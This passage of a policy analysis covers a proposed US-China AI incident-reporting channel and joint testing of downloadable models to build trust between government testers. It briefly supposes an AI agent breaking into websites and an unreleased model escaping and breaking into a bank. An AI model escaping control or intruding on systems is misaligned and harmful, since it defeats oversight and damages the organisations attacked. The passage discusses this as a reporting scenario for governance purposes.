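The incident channel could still reveal something about capability. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such events, then agree on how serious an event must be to require an alert. If one country reported that an unreleased model had escaped and broken into a bank, the other would learn that the model existed and roughly what it could do. A government might delay or soften an alert for that reason.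 Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Exchanging testing methods could lead to a more useful step, in which American and Chinese institutes each test the same downloadable models, such as GLM-5.3, on agreed tasks and compare their scores. The risk would be small because neither side would reveal a secret model, and each could repeat the other's work. If the results matched over several models, American officials would have more reason to trust a Chinese report on an unreleased Chinese model, and Chinese officials would have more reason to trust an American report on Mythos. A good record on public models would not guarantee honesty about secret ones, but it would give each government evidence about the other's testers that it now lacks.
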